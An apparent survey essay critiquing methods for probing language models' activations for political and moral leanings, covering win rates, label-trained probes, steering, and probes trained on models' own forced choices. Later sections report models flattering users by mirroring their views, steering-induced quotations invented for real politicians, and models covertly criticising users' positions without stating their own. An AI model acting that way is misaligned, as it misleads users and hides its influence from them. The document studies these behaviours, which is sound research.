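Tang and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method to decide whether a win rate differs from 50%. Suppose left-wing terms win 60 of 100 pairs. The method excludes a true win rate if it would give either 60 or more wins, or 60 or fewer, less than 2.5% of the time. The remaining rates form the exact 95% interval, which runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. The researcher can't quite rule out 50%, because that rate would give at least 60 wins about 2.8% of the time.

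The interval shrinks with more pairs. If the 70 ideologies divide evenly, 35 left-wing and 35 right-wing terms can form 1,225 pairs. A 60% win rate over all of them has an interval of about 57% to 63%, which looks like clear evidence of a lean.

But the calculation treats every pair as independent, and these pairs reuse the same 70 terms. For example, ten terms on each side make 100 pairs. If six of the left-wing terms score above every right-wing term and the other four score below them all, the left-wing term scores higher in 60 pairs. Those 60 pairs reflect only how ten left-wing terms scored, six high and four low. The exact interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, and even that doesn't account for the chance involved in choosing the right-wing terms.

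A better calculation would resample the terms. The researcher would draw 35 left-wing and 35 right-wing terms at random from the original lists, allowing repeats, recompute the win rate, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies. The 73.2% for the smallest Llama 2 might well still be distinguishable from 50%, but the right's 55.3% in the 4chan model might not be, because it is so close to 50% already.

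The agreement among twelve models is also weaker evidence than it seems. All twelve were tested on the same terms, several come from the same family, and Code Llama is a further-trained Llama 2. If the right-wing list included fascism and the left-wing list had nothing as widely condemned, every model could lean left for that reason alone.

Reused items can inflate a probe's accuracy too. Kirin trained probes to tell from a model's activations which of two replies people had preferred, and first reported 95.2% accuracy for a nonlinear probe and 84.5% for a linear one. But the test set included rows derived from the training pairs, and accuracy fell to about 65% and 61% once each pair was kept entirely in training or testing. Tang and colleagues held back 20% of each harmless set for testing. For word lists, a fair test must hold back words as well as pairs, because the probe can otherwise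 do well by learning a score for each word.

A win rate also doesn't measure margins, because a probability of 0.51 counts as a win just as 0.99 does. Some of these wins are unstable. In the sample output that Tang and colleagues published with their code, "democrat" beats "libertarian" in one row and loses to it in another. A model with almost no preference could still have a high win rate if its tiny differences mostly favor the same side.

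### Association and endorsement

Even a perfectly measured win rate would not show what the model favours. Someone who wants abortion to be legal might still say that "adoption" is a more positive word than "abortion". To answer the prompt, a model only has to pick the more positive word, which it can do from how people use the words, without any view on the law. A win for "social democracy" over "conservatism" also would not show which side the model takes on a specific policy, such as a congestion charge.

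In the careers test, job titles with "female" in front beat the same titles with "male" in eight of the thirteen models. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may come from a stereotype that links women with positive emotions such as empathy. If so, "female physicist" could win for that reason, and the result would be no evidence that the model favours women in physics.

The libertarian results may have a similar explanation. Libertarian ideologies won in all thirteen models, and their win rate rose after the 4chan training. Few people, even among those who support authoritarian policies, use "authoritarian" as praise, so a model that had learned only how people use these words would probably give the same result.

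Tang and colleagues say in their abstract that Mistral "implicitly prefers" left-wing politics, but in the notes to their code they describe a bias for associating "democrat" with more positive emotions. They explain a high win rate in the same terms in their online demo, *BiasProbe*. The evidence supports the second, more modest description.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's associations predict its decisions. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, point out that a model may pair "surgeon" with "John" and still give equal scores to equally good résumés from men and women. They also note that tests on word vectors often fail to correlate with what models do in practical tasks. But Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, discusses an experiment in which Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues asked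 chat models to assign words such as "home" and "management" to Julia or Ben, and the models' associations did predict their choices in related decision tasks. Those decisions were closely related to the associations being tested, though, much more so than a verdict on abortion is to an ideology's name.

Activations also provide evidence that models represent positive words and support for policies more similarly than this objection suggests. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which its activations varied most, and positions along it correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892. They then had the model classify single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. The words' positions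 along the direction from the value statements correlated at 0.964 with their positions along a direction derived from the word task.

If the older models worked the same way, a probe trained on happy and sad could also pick up support for policies. But when Lu and colleagues had the model judge statements about alphabetical order, the support direction matched a direction for right and wrong answers even more closely, with a correlation of 0.995. A high score could therefore mean that the model represents something as good, as true or as worth supporting, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Lu and colleagues also recorded activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to give its judgment, while Tang and colleagues recorded them at the words being compared, so the close match may not hold there.

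### Other harmless questions, other answers

A probe trained on emotions and one trained on numbers might rank the same ideologies differently. Tang and colleagues found that the choice of harmless set significantly affected their probes' accuracy, and they give this as a reason for averaging over three sets. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one set, but it can hide differences between them. Left-wing win rates of 80%, 60% and 40% from the three probes would average 60%, and so would three rates of 60%. In the first case the left is ahead on two probes and behind on the third, so researchers should report the three rates separately.

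They also reply to the worry that a probe might line up with political terms by chance. Their training objective is convex, so it has no false peaks for the fitting to get stuck on, and they expect the same θ from any starting point. This addresses randomness in the fitting, but not the choice of training words. The argument also fails if some θ ranks every training pair correctly. Making θ larger then always improves the fit, so no best θ exists and the result depends on when the fitting stops. With several thousand weights and a few hundred words, that can easily happen. According to the notes to the code, a later version of the paper would probably use different datasets, so sensitivity to the training words is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one.

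In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct check on a modern probe of the same general type. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, drawn from thousands across five datasets, and trained a probe to predict how strongly the model favoured each task. They then left out one dataset at a time, refitted everything, and measured the cosine between the original and new probe directions. In a space this large, the cosine is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.959 down to 0.705, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. The new directions still resembled the original, but a shift of that size could reorder items with similar scores, and political terms may be such items.

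Gilg and colleagues also added a control that the 2023 study lacked, training a second probe to predict Gemma's preferences from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector representing its content. If this probe does as well as the one trained on Gemma's activations, the content of the text may be enough to explain the score. The Gemma probe predicted Gemma's task choices better, but the two probes were about equally good at separating Democratic from Republican statements in opinion surveys. The researchers caution that the encoder probe may also have learned something about value, since it was trained on the same preferences. Even so, a probe trained on harmless choices can separate left from right using little more than what the statements are about.

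## Probes trained on labelled political and moral text

Most researchers who probe a model for politics train their probes directly on political material instead of harmless comparisons. People supply the labels, which may be a lawmaker's voting record, the party of a tweet's author, or the side that a statement defends. These labels are plentiful and hard to dispute, but they don't measure what the model favours.

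### Lawmakers and news outlets

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small chat models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) for a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). Each prompt ended with the words "said that", and they recorded the activations at that point, just before the statement. Each politician had a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from votes in Congress and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

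They probed *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it needed 1,024 probes. For each head, they chose the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where x is the head's activation for one politician and y is that politician's score. The second term penalises large weights, which helps to stop the probe from fitting noise when it has only a few hundred names to learn from.

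The researchers trained linear probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. For the best head in each model, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was about 0.85, where 1 means the same order. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so probes on these heads can't simply fit any labels.

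However, a probe that had learned only each politician's party would do about as well. If two parties are equal in size and do not overlap on the scale, party membership alone has a rank correlation of √3/2, or 0.87, with the exact scores. Averaging the 32 best heads gave correlations between 0.86 and 0.89. The models may represent differences within each party, but these figures are not good evidence that they do.

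The models could also have recalled facts about each name. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts for statements from 400 news outlets. They compared the probes' predictions with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst rate each article. The rank correlations were 0.80 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. News outlets have no voting record, so the direction applies beyond Congress. Nourji (2026) extends the method to the European Parliament. But in both of Kim and colleagues' tests, the prompt names a person or outlet for the model to imitate, so the probes may only be detecting whose view the model is about to express.

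Steering gave further evidence that the models use these directions. Kim and colleagues added multiples of the probe weights to the best heads while the models wrote about nine issues, then had GPT-4o rate the slant of each text. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. Stronger steering to the right made the text more conservative. The correlation between steering strength and rated conservatism was 0.61 for Llama and about 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion.

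Without steering, Mistral's texts were rated liberal on average, as were those of the other two models. But when the researchers ran the probes over essays on many policy issues, Mistral's scores showed a possible conservative skew. The prompts were different, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, someone who judged Mistral's lean by the probe scores alone might have called it conservative.

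### Congressional tweets

Votes show where a politician stands but not how partisans talk, so Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled with the author's party. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a logistic probe for each layer on the last token's activation.

| Layer | AUC on held-out tweets |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
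| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.935 |
| Later layers | up to about 0.945 |

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one worked much worse than training a probe, with an AUC of 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, which may be right, but a single dimension could produce the same gap. Suppose each activation had just two numbers, a tweet's length added the same large amount to both, and a Republican author added 1 to the first. If the two parties' tweets were equally long on average, the difference of averages would be (1, 0), and scores along that direction would vary mostly with length. A trained probe could use the weights (1, −1), which cancel the effect of length and keep the effect of party.

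Tam also asked the model directly which party each author belonged to, and it was right 64.4% of the time. Tweets without partisan content reduce accuracy more than they reduce AUC. (Tam's example is Republican senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus" tweet.) But such tweets can't explain the whole gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's AUC. If the model recognised every partisan tweet and guessed on the rest, an accuracy of 64.4% would mean that 71% of tweets had no partisan content, and no probe could then score an AUC above about 0.75.

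So the activations contain party information that the model doesn't use in its answer. The model isn't necessarily withholding that information, because the probe had learned from well over 100,000 labelled tweets which topics and phrases each party used in those years, while the model had to answer from a single tweet. Some of the probe's success could also come from recognising individual members, if tweets by the same person appear in both the training and test data. A stricter test would use only members whose tweets were not in the training data, as Kim and colleagues did with their politicians.

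Tam then used sparse autoencoders to find out which features make up the direction. Of the ten features with the largest weights at layer 18, five were clearly partisan. One activated on attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most strongly were all Republican. Another activated on voting rights, and its top thirty tweets were all Democratic. A third activated on heated language from both parties. The direction therefore reflects the topics each party talks about as well as its positions, so a neutrally worded question about voting rights could score as Democratic because of its subject.

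### Steering with the tweet direction

Tam steered the model at layer 18 on 150 unfinished sentences, shifting the activation by 15% to 30% of its size. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing comprehensive coverage for every American, and when pushed right, it described "a nightmare for taxpayers". Steering also changed where in the United States it suggested moving, with Austin and Portland in one direction and Oklahoma City and Omaha in the other. Its answers about which car to buy and how to power a home barely changed.

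The published examples also include failures:

- **Wrong stance.** Pushed right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, an idea with mostly Democratic support, the leftward push produced a warning against it and the rightward push produced a defence of its legality.
- **Invented quotations.** The model attributed made-up statements to real politicians and commentators, usually ones from the side it was being pushed towards.
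- **Incomplete removal.** Taking the direction out of the activations gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but "Medicare for All would" still continued with a conservative criticism.

Tam suggests that the lean remaining after removal may come from the rest of the model, from other partisan dimensions, or from later layers that rebuild the signal. The wrong stances suggest that a direction trained on tweets may capture how a Republican sounds, including whom a Republican would quote, better than which policies a Republican supports. Pushing the activations the same distance along random directions would help show how much of the change is political.

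### One axis or several

A probe trained on party labels reduces a person's political views to a single score. Republicans in Congress tend to favour both lower taxes and tighter abortion laws, so a probe can separate the parties by using either view or a mixture of the two. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to economic and social conservatism, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal abortion (1, −1), someone who wants high taxes and an abortion ban (−1, 1), and a centrist (0, 0) all score 0.

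Political scientists often use two axes for this reason. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), for example, places European parties and language models on an economic axis and a social and cultural one.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, used four dimensions inside the model:

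| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

One study used GPT-4o to write roughly 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines. It then trained separate directions for each dimension in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the linear probes classified held-out statements with 96% accuracy.

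At layer 8 of that model, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that early layers mix left and right and later layers separate them. The 0.85 comes from the least accurate of their three methods, which takes the main line of variation between paired statements. This method may have picked up something nonpolitical that the statements shared.

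A test on new material is better evidence against a single axis. An ordinary left-right probe was accurate on statements like those in its training set but less accurate on statements based on a political quiz and a media-bias website. The four separate probes remained accurate. However, they were also trained on GPT-4o's portrayal of each side, so their accuracy shows only that they detect these positions when a text states them.

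Hu and colleagues also looked at which words the models were closest to producing at each layer. When they steered Mistral to the right and asked about the social impact of taxing the rich, words such as "negative" led in the middle layers, but "subject" replaced them in the last two, as if the model were about to call the question subjective. Llama 3 8B also moved towards "neutral" when they steered it against the view in the prompt. They take this as evidence that a model's final answer can differ from its internal opinion. But the right-wing push came from the steering, so the experiment shows that late layers can override a stance, not whether the model had one before it was steered.

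### Using a direction in other tasks

If a direction represented the model's own politics, steering along it should have similar effects across political tasks. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this with directions trained by the method of Kim and colleagues. In one task, three models judged whether 240 policy statements were liberal, neutral or conservative, while Zhang varied the strength of the steering and the number of heads it affected. The table gives the correlation between the steering strength and the average judgment. A negative number means that a model pushed left called more statements conservative. (The paper's numbering of the labels implies the opposite sign, but its caption and diagram support this reading.)

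| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

When steered left, Llama 2 called more statements conservative, much as a person who moves left may find everyone else more conservative. Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse, calling more statements liberal. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 does not separate its own position from the bias it perceives in a text. A simpler possibility is that steering made the word "liberal" more likely regardless of the statement. In two of the three models, the sign of the correlation also depended on how many attention heads Zhang steered. Each correlation uses only seven steering strengths, so a figure like −0.99 shows a steady trend but not necessarily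 a large effect.

In the second task, the models said whom a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For the liberal, they nearly always named Biden, however hard Zhang pushed them. For the conservative, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama 2 became more likely to name Biden when pushed right. It is not very surprising that the answers for the liberal were stable, because the question has an obvious answer that a model can give without any political leaning of its own.

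The third task was to rewrite partisan statements neutrally. Pushing Llama 2 left made it add phrases like "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights, and pushing it right made its output partly incoherent. A push in either direction can therefore make a supposedly neutral rewrite partisan.

Zhang (2026), in a thesis that extends the paper, also took a probe trained on politicians' names and applied it to 550 official portraits, using a model that processes both text and images. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the politicians' voting scores. According to Zhang, the model probably recognises some of the faces and represents identity, party and ideology along a shared direction. If so, a high score can mean that the model has recognised a Republican, even when the input contains nothing about policy.

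### What "moral" components respond to

Moral probes have a similar problem, because a component that responds to moral text may be responding to something else in that text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to separate sentences about six moral concerns, such as care and fairness, from matched neutral sentences. The probes' six directions were distinct but overlapped much more than directions for comparable nonmoral concepts. Further probes separated moral dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". But the labels recorded only whether a sentence posed a moral dilemma, not which side should win, so these probes could not have detected a judgment even if the models represented one.

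Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built controls for this kind of problem. In the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that affects the next word could be responding to the moral content, to judgments of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally".

They began by finding the attention heads that affect moral answers in 14 open models. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase, copied in one head's output from the better version, and measured how far the answer moved. This gave them ten heads per model that looked moral. They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases:

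- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child
- 107 pairs about another standard, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it
- 40 descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after good or bad weather

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. They showed every pair with and without the word "morally" and wrote down their hypotheses before running any model on the pairs.

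Nearly every head has a larger effect on moral prompts, so comparing raw effects would have been misleading. In the smallest Llama model, the raw effects of 442 of the 512 heads differed significantly between the original moral and control prompts. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. For example, if the ten heads have a combined effect of 0.3 out of a total of 0.6 on a moral pair, and 0.1 out of 0.2 on an etiquette pair, their raw effect is three times as large on the moral pair, but their share is 50% on both.

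The ten heads were not specific to morality and seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other standards was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). On 400 short scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing the heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads were just as involved when something good or bad merely happened to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle.

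By contrast, the sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases ending in that word as on moral phrases, and nearly inactive when the word was missing.

The models represented which standard applied. A linear classifier could identify it from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but it did equally well with ten random heads. When the researchers removed the direction for moral words from eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair usually fell by only 2% to 11%. A probe can therefore be very accurate at detecting something that has little effect on the model's verdict.

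These results come from short phrases that the models completed as plain text, so they may not carry over to an assistant's answers in conversation. The method would still suit political probes. A researcher could check whether a supposedly partisan direction responds just as strongly to nonpolitical praise and blame, or to party names in sentences that take no side.

### From a score to a lean

Suppose a researcher runs Tam's probe on "Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre?", gets a score on the Democratic side, and concludes that the model leans left. The conclusion needs four premises:

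1. **The probe separates the two sides on text it has not seen.** The evidence for this is good, both for congressional tweets and for statements on four separate dimensions.
2. **It separates them by the positions they take, rather than by subject, speaker or wording.** The evidence is mixed. The transfer from politicians to news outlets supports it, but Tam's topic features and the recognition of politicians' faces count against it.
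3. **The score means the same thing on a neutral question as on the training text, and zero marks the political middle.** The support is weak. A question about traffic differs from a politician's tweet in many ways besides its politics, and a high AUC says nothing about where the middle is.
4. **When a prompt takes no side and names no speaker, the position represented in the activations is the one the model favours.** None of these studies supports this.

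The last premise is needed to infer that the model has a political lean and not just knowledge of politics. Without it, the score could reflect which party usually proposes such charges, who would typically ask the question, or which answer the user seems to want. A neutral model that knows how both sides talk could produce every successful result in the political studies. Steering can't rule this out, because it works in both directions and so doesn't show which way the model would go without it.

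*The Neutral Mask* (2026) scores 84 prompts along Tam's direction, and reading a lean from those scores requires the same premise. To support it, a researcher would have to show that the scores on neutral questions predict which side the model itself picks, and do so better than the questions' wording does. A researcher could also link the probe to the model's choices from the start by training it on those choices instead of human labels.

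## Probes trained on the model's own forced choices

Researchers record which of two options the model picks, then train a probe to predict those picks from the model's activations. Because the labels come from the model's own choices, nobody has to decide which text counts as conservative. If the probe also predicts the model's picks on new questions, its score is connected to what the model favours in a way that training on party labels can't provide.

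Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. The prompts told the models to reply with only A or B. The researchers then gave every outcome a mean score μ and a variance σ², and chose the values that best explained the picks under the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

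where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, the fraction is 0.6, and the model should pick x about 73% of the time. This works much like the Bradley-Terry model, except that some outcomes can have noisier scores than others.

Linear probes could predict these scores from the activations, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also collected models' choices among 150 American policy proposals and found that most models chose similarly, in line with earlier reports of a left lean. But they based that result on the choices alone, without a probe.

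Directions found this way can strongly affect choices. When Gilg and colleagues added their probe's direction to Gemma's activations on the text of one task and subtracted it from those on the other, Gemma's chance of choosing the task where it was added was about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered that chance to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect.

In both of these studies the model had to choose openly. Pradhan and colleagues first established which side a model picks, then tried to read that side from its activations while it answered requests that didn't require it to choose.

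### One question, four requests

Of the 220 questions, 50 each are about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 are about how far people should rely on AI. One is whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare, and another is whether an adults-only wedding is acceptable. The two opposing stances on each question are similar in length and tone.

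Three of the six models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, are closed, so outsiders can't record their activations. The other three, Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, have open weights. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Every model received each question in four framings, always in a new conversation:

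- **Forced choice.** The model reads both stances and then "If you had to come down on one side, which would it be?"
- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one stance, in the voice of someone who holds it.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans towards one stance, and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally and again leans one way. For example, their plane has just landed and they want to stand up straight away.

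The forced choice is the reference point, and it has the weaknesses of any forced choice. In the other framings, the researchers ran each stance separately, three times.

Two other language models scored how strongly each answer supported either stance, from −4 to +4. Their scores had a correlation of 0.98, but there were no human scores to compare them with, so both models could have made the same mistakes. Pradhan and colleagues then set the signs so that a positive score always means support for the side the model under study had picked.

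### Own influence and ask influence

Each question now has a pair of scores. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side (or requests an argument for it), and s₂ the score when the user leans the other way. Then

m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Pradhan and colleagues call m *own influence* and d *ask influence*. If the scores are +3 and −1, then m = 1 and d = 2. The midpoint of the answers is one point towards the model's own side, and each answer moves two points from that midpoint to follow the user.

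A model that fully supports each user's own view scores +4 and −4, so m = 0 and d = 4. A model that fully supports its own side regardless of who asks scores +4 twice, so m = 4 and d = 0. If both numbers are near zero, the model supports neither side, at least on average.

In one real example, Claude Sonnet 5 had picked "acceptable" for asking a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who leaned towards "acceptable" scored +1.5, and its reply to a user who leaned against it scored +2.0, so m = 1.75 and d = −0.25. Both replies began by offering to test the user's view and ended up favoring "acceptable".

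In advocacy, d averaged 3.87 across all models and questions and m was close to zero. All six models can therefore argue either side with almost no trace of their own pick. In the hypothetical framing, every model followed the user less and its own pick more. The advice framing lowered d by another half point on average and left m about the same.

### What the models did on policy

The table gives averages for the 50 policy questions in the hypothetical framing. "Forced-choice strength" is how strongly the model backed its pick when told to choose, on the scale from 0 to 4.

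| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Forced-choice strength | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly support whatever the user already thinks. Subtracting d from m gives the average score for users who disagree with the model. For Ministral this is −2.74, which is fairly strong support for the side it didn't pick.

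Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, and on some questions it does. Grok opened every reply on cancelling student debt with "No.", whichever way the user leaned. But across all the policy questions, the same subtraction gives Grok an average of 0.11 for users who disagree with it, so those users got almost no net support for either side.

Policy was also where the models pressed their own side least, and moral dilemmas where they pressed it most. (The paper puts the difference at more than fourfold for every model. That can't be right for Grok on this scale, since four times 1.52 is over 6 and the maximum is 4.)

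Sonnet and Muse look almost identical when they give advice, but under forced choice Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. None of Muse's 282 scored policy replies stated the model's own view. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that both models withhold their positions, which are strong in Muse and weak in Sonnet.

This distinction matters to anyone who wants to use a probe, because a weak position gives the probe less to detect. But the distinction rests on the text of the forced-choice answers. A model trained to hedge everywhere will also hedge when told to choose, and the judges will give it a low score whether its position is weak or firm but cautiously expressed. Sonnet's average of 1.96 corresponds to "moderate" support on the judges' scale, so it did favor some sides.

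Sonnet's policy advice tilts slightly, with an m of 0.31 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.47). Muse's interval, −0.13 to 0.23, includes zero. Sonnet's forced choices were weaker than Muse's, but its policy advice reflected them slightly more.

Also, a user who says "Help me think this through" isn't requesting a verdict. Either model might have abstained at a different rate if the user had pressed for one, as Timoneda's scripted users did.

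### Criticism without disclosure

A model can push a user towards its side without saying that it has one. To measure this, two classifier models looked for replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly. They separately looked for replies that stated a view as the model's own, this time without seeing which way the user leaned. These are the results for the hypothetical framing in all five domains:

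| Model | Replies that one-sidedly criticise the user's position | Share of those that state the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

Overall, 85% of the critical replies didn't state a view as the model's own. The paper's term for this, "covert", fits some models better than others. When Grok writes that governments should not cancel student debt, its position is clear to the user even without the words "I think". The term better suits Sonnet's reply to a user who leaned towards splitting a small team's code across several repositories. Sonnet offered to test the idea, then favoured the single repository it had picked under forced choice.

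The more useful result for probing is that models one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's forced choice, and in 16% when the user leaned towards it. They one-sidedly praised the opposing side in 36% and 4% of replies respectively. Every model showed the gap. The forced choices therefore predict something about a model's answers in separate conversations where nobody told it to choose, which is a good reason to take them seriously as an anchor.

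Some of that gap may arise because one stance is easier to attack. A model would then tend to pick the other stance, and to find more to criticise when a user defends the weaker one. It would still be favouring one side, but it might do so without drawing on a stored opinion.

### How the probe works

The probe predicts whether the stance in the prompt matches the model's own choice. For example, if the model chose in favour of a city charging drivers to enter its centre, a prompt that supports the charge counts as a match.

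1. The researcher writes two prompts. In one, the user leans towards the charge, and the label is "agree". In the other, the user leans against it, and the label is "disagree". Both labels exist before the model writes anything.
2. The model processes each prompt, and the researcher records its activations at every layer. Pradhan and colleagues took them at the last token of the stance and at the token where the response begins.
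3. The researcher divides the questions into five groups, called folds, trains a logistic probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth. Each fold takes a turn as the test.
4. Both prompts about the charge always stay in the same fold, which avoids the kind of leak that inflated Kirin's first results.

For Ministral on policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. The baseline is close to half because every question supplies one prompt of each kind. With only fifty questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 79% to 97% if each question counts as one independent observation, but it is still well above the baseline.

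The activations contained Ministral's own choice even though its policy answers follow the user so closely that someone who read only its replies to one user would learn mostly what that user thought.

The probe measures agreement with a stance. To infer a political lean from that, a researcher has to show the model both stances and use human labels to decide which is left-wing. Suppose the probe gives a 0.8 chance of agreement when the user favours the charge and 0.3 when the user opposes it. These readouts are consistent, so the researcher can record that the model favours the charge. If both were 0.7, the probe would have found agreement with opposite stances, and the researcher should record no position.

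Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the probe carries over to other prompts. A probe trained in one framing worked in the other two, and the directions fitted in each framing were similar. However, the framings reuse the same questions and stances, so transfer between them is strong evidence only if the test also excludes the training questions. The paper describes excluding them only for tests within a domain.

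Testing a probe on a domain it wasn't trained on avoids this problem, because a question about code review can't have appeared among the policy questions. A probe trained on four domains could still predict the model's choices in the fifth. But the directions fitted in different domains differed, which may seem odd if the probes work on each other's questions.

Transfer between policy and moral questions doesn't require a single "agreement direction" in the model. Suppose, for example, that agreement adds 1 to each of two numbers in the activation, so that "agree" is (1, 1) and "disagree" is (0, 0). A policy probe might use only the first number, with weights (1, 0), and a moral probe only the second, with weights (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, yet each probe separates agreement from disagreement perfectly in both domains.

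### What the probe may be detecting

A probe can predict a model's picks without detecting a political or moral position. If a model usually picks the more moderate of two stances, a probe that detects moderate wording would do well on new questions in every domain, and so would a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations.

Pradhan and colleagues checked whether the probe had only learned to recognise sentences written as the first of the two stances. Such a probe would do badly on questions where the model picked the second stance, but theirs beat chance whichever stance the model picked. However, a probe for moderate or sensible-sounding wording would also pass this check.

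Gilg and colleagues used a stricter control, a second probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder. Pradhan and colleagues report no such control, but their data would allow another test. Ministral and Qwen must disagree on some of the 220 questions, and on those a probe for Ministral should predict Ministral's pick and not Qwen's. If it predicted both models' picks equally well overall but failed where they differ, it would be detecting what language models in general tend to choose.

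A model can also represent several kinds of agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for genuine agreement, agreement that only flatters the user's belief, and praise. In three models, steering along one of these directions changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the others. Flattering agreement is unlikely to explain Ministral's result, because Ministral agrees with users on both sides, and a signal that appears equally often in both kinds of prompt can't separate them. A general signal that a statement sounds right is harder to rule out, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's direction for supporting policies closely matched its direction for correct answers.

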